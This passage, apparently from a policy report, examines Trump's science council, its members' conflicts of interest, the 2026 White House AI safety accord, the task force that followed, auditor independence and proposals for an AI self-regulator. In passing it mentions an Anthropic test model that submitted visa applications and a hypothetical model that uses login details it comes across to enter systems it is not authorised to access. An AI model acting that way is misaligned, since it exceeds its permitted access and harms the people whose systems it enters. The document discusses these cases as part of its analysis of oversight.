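The number of university researchers is a better measure of the change. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counts 19 academics among the 28 members of Biden's council, excluding the chairs, and seven among the 13 on Trump's first council. Every other council since 2001 had at least ten.

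Almost everyone on the new council runs or used to run a company. Taylor notes that companies' representatives on earlier councils were usually heads of research or chief technology officers, and only two of the seven on Trump's first council were chief executives. Mayorkas could expect chief executives to adopt his board's guidelines, but this council only advises the President. A head of research could probably explain how a model fails at least as well as a chief executive, and would have less responsibility for the share price.

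### The objections and the administration's case

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that nearly every member has a direct financial stake in the policies the council is supposed to advise on. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that the council had "not a single biologist", which he thought would leave the country badly prepared for advances in biotechnology. But Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su outstanding in science and technology.

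The Revolving Door Project argues that the council lets executives lobby the President and his closest advisers without needing lobbyists. But several members hardly needed a council to get that access. Huang has said publicly that the administration is available every time he calls. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg helped shape the White House accord of September 2026, which he seems to have started thinking about at a state dinner.

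For executives on the council, the main benefit may be information. Under the order, agencies must give the co-chairs the scientific and technical information the council needs, as far as the law permits. The co-chairs can also request security clearances so that members can advise on classified matters. An executive could learn a good deal this way about what officials fear and plan to buy, which would be an advantage over rivals without a seat.

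The administration's case for its choices rests on the council's purpose. The order describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative, to be achieved partly by empowering entrepreneurs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) adds that the council will champion bold investments and the removal of bureaucratic barriers. It also argues that ideological agendas have put group identity ahead of merit in science. If the goal is to build things faster than China, people who have built very large technology companies are an obvious source of advice, since Huang and Su know what delays chip production and DeWitte knows what it takes to get a reactor approved.

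This is a fairly good argument for having them on the council, but a weaker one for having so few other people. The council also advises on science and education, and the letter from Congress gives an example of the advice it could lack. Trump's budget request for 2026 sought to cut federal research spending by 22%. University scientists could tell the President what such a cut would do to their laboratories, but Martinis is the only one left on the council.

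Councils have historically reflected the priorities of the president who chose them, so Evans was not surprised by the appointments. This also limits the value of the council's support, because the President learns little new when advisers he chose for their enthusiasm about AI recommend deploying it faster.

### David Sacks's waivers

The case of co-chair David Sacks shows how conflict-of-interest waivers can work for someone with a large portfolio. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and served as Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026. As a special government employee in that job, he was subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. The Revolving Door Project reports that he advised Trump on the AI Action Plan and helped negotiate the deal that let Nvidia sell AI chips to China and the United Arab Emirates.

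The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for digital assets and one for AI. They allowed him to work on policy in both fields while keeping some investments that the policy could affect. The White House reasoned that he had sold most of the relevant holdings and that the rest were probably too small to influence him. He and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related investments by the time he joined the government.

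The New York Times reviewed Sacks's financial disclosures and counted 708 remaining investments in technology companies, including 449 with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. He said he had followed the ethics rules and that his side had rebutted the newspaper's accusations in detail before it published them.

The count and the waivers can both be accurate. A venture fund may hold small stakes in hundreds of start-ups, and 449 of them could be worth less than one large block of Nvidia shares. The legal test is whether an interest is substantial enough to affect someone's judgment, which neither the number of companies nor the amount he sold can show. To check the White House's conclusion, a reader would need to know the value of what he kept and, ideally, roughly how much it might rise if AI policy favored the industry.

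Start-up stakes make this harder still, because their value depends so much on the future. A stake that looks trivial when an official signs the waiver can become very valuable within a year, partly because of policies its owner worked on. It would help if waivers for these stakes expired quickly or required the owner to report large gains.

The order gives Sacks's co-chair seat to the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, a job he was leaving when the White House announced the council. The announcement still named him as co-chair and did not mention a new waiver. His 2025 waivers concerned his work as an adviser. If he is now a special government employee on the council, he could qualify for the more generous committee waiver. As co-chair, he can also put questions to the council and help decide who works on the answers, so his investments matter more than an ordinary member's.

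### Which ethics rules cover the others

Neither the order nor the White House's announcement specifies whether the other members are special government employees or representatives. The phrase "distinguished individuals and representatives" could support either reading. Members receive no pay, but special government employees can also be unpaid, so this doesn't settle their status. The order covers their travel costs under the rules for people "serving intermittently in the government service", which perhaps points slightly towards employee status.

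Whether members are special government employees or representatives matters a great deal for someone like Huang. Nvidia took in $216 billion in the year before his appointment, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI, and most of his fortune is in its shares. As a special government employee, he would probably need a committee waiver to work on any particular matter affecting the company, whereas he would not need one as a representative.

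Even employee status might not restrict Huang much. A general assessment of AI risk is probably too broad to count as a particular matter. A recommendation to put tracking devices in advanced AI chips could well be narrow enough, because it would affect a small, identifiable group of companies. Huang might therefore be allowed to help assess a risk but have to recuse himself when the council discussed measures such as chip tracking to address it.

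The White House could clear up most of this by publishing each member's status and any waivers. That would take very little work and would not require anyone to leave the council.

### Could a court order a different membership?

Opponents of a committee have sometimes asked judges to enforce FACA's "fairly balanced" requirement. The results have been mixed, partly because judges disagree about whether they can enforce it.

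In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), consumer groups challenged a committee on food safety that had members from the food industry but none from consumer organisations. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the committee by two votes to one, with each judge writing a separate opinion. Judges Daniel Friedman and Harry Edwards both thought that courts could decide such cases, but Friedman found this committee balanced enough for its technical work, while Edwards thought that leaving out consumer advocates broke the law. Judge Laurence Silberman sided with the committee because he thought that the law gave judges no usable standard for deciding which viewpoints a committee needs.

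Friedman's approach makes the committee's task very important. In *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, the same court had accepted a presidential panel of business executives in 1983 because its job was to apply private-sector management methods to government costs, a subject on which executives were the natural people to consult. The Trump administration could make a similar argument about a council on innovation. But in its order, the administration also asks the council for advice on education and for information on the American worker and national security, and promises diverse perspectives. That broader task makes it harder to argue that technology executives cover it.

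The best precedent for a challenger is *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020), which concerned a commission on policing that Trump had ordered in 2019. Attorney General William Barr appointed its members, all from law enforcement, although the commission's work included relations between the police and the public. Judge John Bates ruled that the commission violated FACA's fair-balance requirement and other parts of the act. He did not pick new commissioners, and the commission later published its report with a court-ordered disclaimer about the violations.

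A challenge to PCAST would be harder than the one to Barr's commission. That commission had only one kind of member, while PCAST has a university physicist and two people from nuclear energy, so the government could point to some variety. It could also argue that the President has not finished making appointments. Trump chose the members himself, and the usual law for challenging agencies does not cover the President. Judges are also reluctant to give a president direct orders. A challenger might instead sue the Secretary of Energy, since the order gives the Secretary most of the President's duties under FACA, but the Secretary cannot appoint members.

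EPIC overcame a similar obstacle in its case against the National Security Commission on AI by asking for mandamus, which is available only to enforce a clear legal duty. The duty to announce a meeting meets that test, but the duty to be "fairly balanced" is much less clear, and a judge who agreed with Silberman would reject a claim based on it.

FACA's duties come from Congress, so a president cannot cancel them by order. The order's final clause, which states that the order creates no enforceable rights, is therefore less of a problem for challengers than it looks. Still, a court seems very unlikely to tell Trump whom to appoint. Challengers could more realistically win a ruling that the council is unbalanced, perhaps with a warning printed at the front of its report or limits on how the government may use it.

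### The request for an AI risk report

On October 15, 2026, the new White House task force on AI, made up of cabinet members and other officials, agreed to commission a report from the council. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the council is to evaluate AI risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
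- model control and accountability

Trump chose the members for a different job. Sacks wrote in March that the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. People suited to that task may be poorly placed to judge whether their own products are dangerous.

Brin and Zuckerberg have the most direct conflict, because Google and Meta develop advanced models that would come under all three headings. An assessment would have to consider whether such models help hackers or people trying to make biological weapons, and what their developers should do about it. Google and Oracle, Catz and Ellison's company, also run large cloud businesses, so a chapter on infrastructure could lead to security requirements for both. Huang and Su would be affected if "model control" came to include limits on who can buy AI chips. Andreessen and Sacks have investments in many of the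 companies that would have to follow any new rules.

Members could also be too harsh on companies without a seat. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI and Anthropic and would benefit from a report that described either rival's models as unusually risky. Trump's officials had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June, so criticism in a presidential report might have serious consequences.

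Some of the members' interests conflict, which may provide some protection. Andreessen's firm has long defended open models, while Google makes most of its AI money from closed ones, so they would probably watch each other's drafting closely on that question. The members' interests are more aligned on whether the government should require independent testing before release or make developers liable for harm. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Democrats plan bills on both subjects when they take control of Congress in January 2027. A presidential report that found little need for such rules would help companies that oppose them.

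Cooper's complaint about the lack of biologists matters more now than it did in March because the council has to assess biosecurity. Friedberg, who runs a company that modifies crops, is probably the member whose business is closest to the subject. There is also no member known mainly for work on cybersecurity, which Biden's White House listed among its council's areas of expertise.

The council can fill these gaps, because the order tells it to seek information from universities, nonprofits and others, and allows it to set up technical advisory groups. Subcommittees have done most of the work on past councils, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, have largely prepared the reports. Good staff could produce a careful assessment that the members changed very little. But Trump's order has the subgroups give "preliminary information directly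 to the PCAST", and FACA's openness rules may not apply to a subgroup that reports only to its parent committee. Outsiders might then see the final text without learning who had removed or softened a finding.

### What has appeared so far

No part of the risk report had appeared by early December 2026. Rock-Torcivia wrote in March that the council's first recommendations were due within 90 days, or by the end of June. Yet *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, was still announcing the council's first meeting in November.

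That meeting was due on November 6, and the announcement said the council would advise the task force. The administration cancelled the meeting. The Energy Department's website briefly gave November 13 as the new date, but the department withdrew that too. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked the delay to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections that week. Technology shares had also fallen sharply the day before the cancellation. Either might have made it a bad time for a public meeting of technology billionaires. The White House did not answer when asked why it cancelled, according to *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

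The task force has 120 days to finish its work, which means a deadline of about mid-February 2027 if the period began at its October meeting. The council's staff and subgroups may have been drafting in private since then. FACA would still normally require the full council to discuss the report at a meeting announced in advance, and the holidays leave few convenient dates. If the council holds only one public meeting before the deadline, its members will have little time to question a draft, and biologists and security researchers outside the council will have even less.

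## The White House accord of September 2026 and the task force that followed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary safety promises that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to put controls on its most capable models, have an outside auditor check the controls, and send the results to a committee of its own board. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force of officials that later asked his science council for a report on AI risk.

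Vendor members of the government's earlier AI bodies gave advice. Under the accord, the companies write the safety controls and choose who inspects them, while officials set dates and ask about progress. Membership therefore matters less here than who learns of an unwelcome finding and who can stop it from being passed on.

### What the companies promised

The signing followed months of debate about AI agents meddling with government websites and healthcare data, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

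Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits":

- The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
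- An internal team makes sure that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and oversees the response.

The auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are meant to do. A company whose undemanding controls work perfectly could therefore pass and get a better report than one whose ambitious controls sometimes fail.

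Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, had set up a board committee on safety in 2024. But the accord did get six rivals to make the same promises on the same day. Outsiders can at least partly check two of these promises, an outside audit and a board committee.

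The accord has no penalties, though its text states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, said at the White House that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion". Trump promised the same day that the government would not limit AI development.

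### Who signed and who didn't

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed instead of Sam Altman, its chief executive. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so the White House counts SpaceX as the sixth company.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although they run the two largest cloud businesses and sell their own AI models. The chip maker AMD did not sign either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and AMD's Lisa Su were both at the White House that day.

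The commitments concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones. That might explain why a company that only rents out computing power would stay out, but it doesn't explain Microsoft's absence, since Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine its models. If either company trains a frontier model, it has not promised under the accord to have anyone audit the controls.

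### The dates set in December

The accord contained no dates, but the White House published a set of them after task force officials met the six companies on December 3. The first two columns below follow Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much power the team has over a release |
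| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when it must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls themselves must be working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting happens, and whether anyone outside learns the result |

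The last item, the board meeting, is the weakest because the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards, but each company will only "aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company hires its auditor a month before the standards the auditor will apply are due. The auditor can use that month to plan, but the company might also ask for help writing the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. They will probably have no finished audit by then, so their first reviews will rest mostly on what management tells them.

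A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but officials could respond with measures like the export controls they used against Anthropic in June. That threat might make companies more punctual, but it is less likely to make them more candid, because a company that fears arbitrary punishment has a reason to hide bad results.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

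Trump did not specify the task force's powers when he announced it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. Counting from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. The task force may therefore have to advise Trump on whether self-policing works before any auditor has finished an audit.

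*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". But according to a White House account of the first meeting, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

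The members disagree about how much oversight the industry needs. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Michael, like David Sacks, is wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. This makes him a slightly odd choice to design the reporting system, though his scepticism might lead him to design one that companies will use.

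Trump promised that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Two days later, Kupor told Curi that he would start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries, and that the group would stay in close touch with the AI companies. His list did not include consumers or religious groups. None of these groups has a seat on the task force, though all of them can offer views.

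### Does the balance rule apply?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) almost certainly does not apply to the task force, because it excludes groups made up entirely of full-time federal employees and every known member is one. The President therefore had no duty under the Act to balance its membership, announce its meetings or let the public read its minutes.

Under *In re Cheney*, a 2005 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, company executives such as Huang could join the task force's discussions without bringing it under FACA. The case concerned an energy policy group that Vice President Dick Cheney had led. The plaintiffs alleged that energy lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members. The court held that a group still consists wholly of officials, and so stays outside FACA, if nobody else has a vote or, where the group works by consensus,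 a veto.

Two things could change the answer. The first is a voting member who comes from outside the government or works for it only occasionally. A judge refused to treat members of the National Security Commission on AI as permanent part-time employees because they met so rarely. The second is the accord's working group, if Clayton and Cairncross use it to ask the six companies for a joint recommendation, such as what the minimum standards should contain. The companies could then become an advisory committee. Meeting them to discuss what each has promised to do probably wouldn't make them one.

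Freedom-of-information requests may not help much either. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the same appeals court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover President Reagan's task force on deregulation, which consisted mostly of cabinet members and had little authority apart from his. The Super Intelligence Force looks similar, but outsiders could still request copies of its records held by the Defense Department or the personnel office, subject to the usual exemptions.

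### Officials with business careers

Several members came to government from finance or technology. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that owns part of OpenAI, until he took over the personnel office in 2025. Michael was Uber's chief business officer until 2017. Clayton was a corporate lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, and later chaired the board of the investment firm Apollo. Bessent ran a hedge fund, and Vance worked in venture capital. Ferguson, the main exception, has spent most of the past decade as a government lawyer.

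This experience is useful for judging a plan that relies on boards and auditors. It may also make Kupor and the others more inclined than an engineer or a safety inspector to see corporate governance as a natural answer to AI risk. They did not invent the plan, though. Zuckerberg had helped shape the accord before the task force existed.

The ethics rules are stricter for these officials than for members of Trump's science council. The Senate confirmed the chair and all three vice chairs to their government jobs, so they must file public financial disclosure reports and ethics agreements listing the assets they will sell or the matters they will stay out of. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, which exempts the Vice President, applies to them, and an accord with six named companies is much more likely to count as a "particular matter" than a general national strategy is. An official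 with a substantial holding in Nvidia would probably need a waiver to negotiate the company's audit terms.

The important entries for Kupor are any rights he kept to profits from his old firm's funds, because partners who leave venture firms often keep such rights for years. A separate federal rule generally keeps new officials away from matters in which a recent employer is a party, but only for a year after they leave that employer. Kupor's year ended before Trump announced the task force, and the rule would not have covered companies that the firm only invests in. These rules do not stop an official from favouring the industry he spent his career in if he no longer owns any of it.

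### Following one bad finding

Following a single problem through the accord makes it easier to judge. Suppose a tester at one of the six companies finds, three weeks before a launch, that a new model sometimes uses login details it comes across to enter systems it isn't authorized to access.

Whether this counts as a problem depends on the company's own standards. If they cover only intrusions that cause damage, the team might never pass on the tester's report. The managers who write the standards usually also want to launch on time. They could withhold the finding without lying to anyone if they had chosen a convenient definition months earlier.

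If the finding counts, the internal safety team has to make sure the company fixes it. An executive can press the team to accept a quick patch and close the matter. The accord provides some protection because the board committee is supposed to receive reports from the team itself. The strength of that protection depends on whether the team can send a report without an executive editing it first, and whether the team's head could be fired for doing so.

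The outside auditor might never see the problem, because management negotiates the contract and can limit the audit to released models or withhold the test records. If the auditor finds the problem anyway, management can dispute it until after the launch. The auditor may also hesitate to press the point, knowing that the company can hire someone else next year.

Avani Desai describes several of these risks in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune. She writes that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She also asks what happens if a firm reviews controls it helped to design. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because, as the article discloses, she is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assessments of this kind. She wants minimum qualifications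 for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. These requirements would suit an accredited firm like hers and might exclude small research groups that understand the models better. The accord's wording on auditors shows that she is right about the gap, but her remedy needs more scrutiny. She concedes that auditing experience alone doesn't qualify anyone to assess every part of an AI system.

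If the auditor reports the problem in full, the directors on the board committee can delay the launch, order more tests or ignore the report. Their independence varies a good deal between companies. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Sergey Brin and Larry Page together control most of those at Google's parent, Alphabet, so directors there owe their seats to people with some of the largest stakes. Anthropic lets a trust choose some of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. That arrangement looks better for this purpose, but those directors must still decide whether to hold back a product that the company needs to sell.

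Under the four commitments, the finding goes no further than the company's board. It may reach the government through Michael's reporting system, if the company decides that the system covers it. Officials could then keep it secret, perhaps for good security reasons, or perhaps because they are reluctant to embarrass an American company in a race with China.

In the company's favour, a tester, a safety team, an auditor and several directors would all know about a finding that gets this far, and any of them might object or leak it. That makes suppression riskier than when only the tester and a manager knew. But people along the way can also gradually soften a finding until it no longer alarms the directors, even though nobody has suppressed it.

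### How financial auditors stay independent

American companies have long chosen and paid the auditors who check their accounts. This arrangement failed badly at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, and could lose both types of income if it upset Enron's managers. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The table compares the accord with the resulting rules and one older rule on illegal acts.

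| Issue | Financial audit of a listed company | Safety audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | A board committee of independent directors, which also sets the fee | The company |
| Other work for the same client | The law bans several kinds, including bookkeeping and designing financial systems | No rule |
| Long relationships | The lead partner must rotate off after five years | No rule |
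| Moving to the client | A firm generally cannot audit a company for a year after one of its audit team takes a top finance job there | No rule |
| Who inspects the auditor | A public oversight board, under the SEC | Nobody named |
| Illegal acts | If the board fails to act on a serious one, the SEC must be told | No equivalent duty |
| Who sees the result | Investors, through the annual report | The board committee |

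Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but it mainly changed who inside the company controls the contract, and then had someone inspect the auditors. Each of the six companies could easily copy the first change without waiting for a law, by having its board committee choose the safety auditor, set the fee and approve any change to the scope. An executive who disliked a finding would then have to persuade the directors to drop the auditor. However, the companies have until December 31 to hire auditors and until the end of January to convene the committees, so management may well have chosen the auditors before the committees meet.

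Inspection matters too, because formal independence does not guarantee careful work. The public oversight board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff pick many of the riskier audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these failures occurred two decades after the reforms, in a profession with detailed standards and a regulator. AI safety auditors have no comparable regulator and agree far less about what a good test looks like.

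A ban on every connection between auditors and AI companies might also leave only auditors who know little about AI. Few organisations can test a frontier model well. Many of their staff have worked for AI companies or hope to, and some of the best evaluators depend on the companies for early access. It would be more practical to start by requiring each auditor to disclose its other income from the company it audits and banning it from reviewing controls it helped to design. Desai mentions another approach, in which accountants and an AI certification body pair a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

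### The critics and the administration's reply

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to get worse as models improve. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

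Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive, and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the layers of auditing would help build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

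Kupor made the most developed case, telling Curi that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost at once and that the worst course would be to regulate as if knowledge about AI stood still. This is a fair objection to a law that prescribes particular tests, but a weaker one to a law that requires an independent audit and leaves the choice of tests to someone who can update them.

He and other officials also answer Pascal's point about liability. They believe that outside audits and reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law, rivaling those of traditional government oversight, because directors who hold a written warning can't safely tell investors that all is well.

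### Testing the reply on listed companies

Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, and for such companies the officials have some good evidence. In 2018, Google staff found a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet did not disclose the flaw, and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. After a newspaper revealed the flaw that October, Alphabet's share price fell and investors sued. An appeals court revived their case in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

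Meta, then called Facebook, also paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had told investors users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. Clayton, who now leads the task force, chaired the SEC at the time. Two of the six signatories have therefore paid substantial sums for not being fully frank with investors about technical failures.

But these cases also show that the remedy is limited. Alphabet paid almost six years after the flaw came to light, and investors could sue only because a newspaper had found out about it. The money compensated shareholders, not the people whose data had leaked. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital and the developer's share price barely moved, investors would have no loss to sue over.

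Companies also have no general duty to tell investors everything that matters. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main anti-fraud rule, although a misleading half-truth does. A board that received a bad audit could often stay within the law by saying nothing about the subject, unless some other rule required disclosure. The anti-fraud rule also covers only information that is important to a reasonable investor. Nvidia earns so much from chips that a serious safety flaw in one of its own models could still be financially minor.

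If written warnings create liability, a cautious company will try to have fewer of them. It can narrow the audit, ask for oral briefings, or have its lawyers commission the work and then claim the findings are confidential legal advice. Companies have tried this last tactic with data breach investigations, with mixed success in court. Kupor's argument therefore partly undermines the audits it is supposed to support, at least where the company controls their scope.

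Company law also gives AI companies a reason to create safety committees. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who set up no system for overseeing a critical risk or who ignore clear warnings. Boeing's directors settled such a case for $237.5 million after two crashes of the 737 Max. The plaintiffs had stressed that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. A safety committee may make an AI company's directors more attentive, but it also gives them a better defence against such a lawsuit if something goes wrong.

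### Testing it on private companies

The argument is weaker for a company whose shares don't trade publicly, though the anti-fraud rules still apply. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a privately held blood-testing company, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million from investors by deceiving them about what its technology could do. An AI company that raised money by claiming that a bad audit was clean could face the same charge.

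However, a private company usually files no quarterly reports, so it makes fewer public statements that could prove false. It also has no daily share price to fall on bad news. Its investors are mostly funds and other companies that bought in under individual contracts, which makes a class action much harder. These investors may also prefer to keep bad news private, since publicity would reduce the value of their stakes. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules on independent audit committees apply only to listed companies, so a private company's board has less practice at the job the accord gives it.

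A stock market listing quickly gives directors who have just read a critical audit a strong reason to disclose the problem. The company must describe its main risks in a registration statement, and buyers can sue it over a material falsehood there without proving that it meant to deceive them. The SEC weakened this incentive in September 2025, when it said it would no longer delay a listing because the company requires investors to take such claims to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, and investors who have to bring their claims one at a time often don't pursue them.

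The FTC can also act against companies, public or private, that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when a company broke its own published privacy promises. Ferguson chairs the FTC and is a vice chair of the task force. If a company announces in December that it will block certain kinds of model behaviour by a certain date, and then falsely tells customers it has done so, he would have grounds to act. A promise of "robust" controls would give him much weaker grounds, so the companies' lawyers have a good reason to keep the December roadmaps vague.

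## Proposals for an industry self-regulator or licensed private overseers

The companies that signed the White House accord choose their own safety auditors, and nobody inspects the auditors' work. Two kinds of proposal would add outside oversight. In the first, AI companies form a self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its members under a federal agency's supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. In the second, a government commission licenses several private certifiers, and each developer picks one to inspect it.

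The two models differ mainly in whether the overseers compete. Companies can usually join only one self-regulatory organisation, so they can't leave for a more lenient one, but they help to run it. Licensed certifiers are supposed to be independent of the companies, but they need them as clients.

### How FINRA works

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, licenses their staff and watches the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. Without that rule, FINRA's penalties would be much weaker, because a firm it expelled could keep trading.

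Under FINRA's by-laws as of 2025, its board has ten industry governors. Large firms have three seats, small firms have three and mid-size firms have one. The other three go to a floor trader, an independent dealer or insurance affiliate, and an investment company affiliate. Public governors must outnumber industry governors, so a full board has at least 11 public governors and, with the chief executive, at least 22 members.

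Member firms elect the seven governors whose seats are assigned by firm size. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors after a nominating committee proposes candidates. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker, but someone who left a brokerage firm more than a year ago can qualify.

FINRA's by-laws require the public majority, while the Securities Exchange Act requires only that "one or more" directors represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The industry could not drop the majority on its own, because FINRA needs the SEC's approval to change its by-laws.

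The SEC can also reject or rewrite FINRA's rules and reverse its penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can go to court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body with the power to keep AI models off the market would face a similar challenge, so its federal supervisor would probably need the power to veto its decisions.

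FINRA is fairly open about its rules and punishments. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, and anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record online. But the Freedom of Information Act does not cover FINRA, its board meets in private, and it keeps its examinations of firms confidential.

### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for AI in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested a standards body under federal oversight, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and pay for a lot of computing power.

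The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, even if the model was foreign or open. Developers of less capable models would be exempt.

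Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Companies would struggle to arrange this themselves, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may well break antitrust law.

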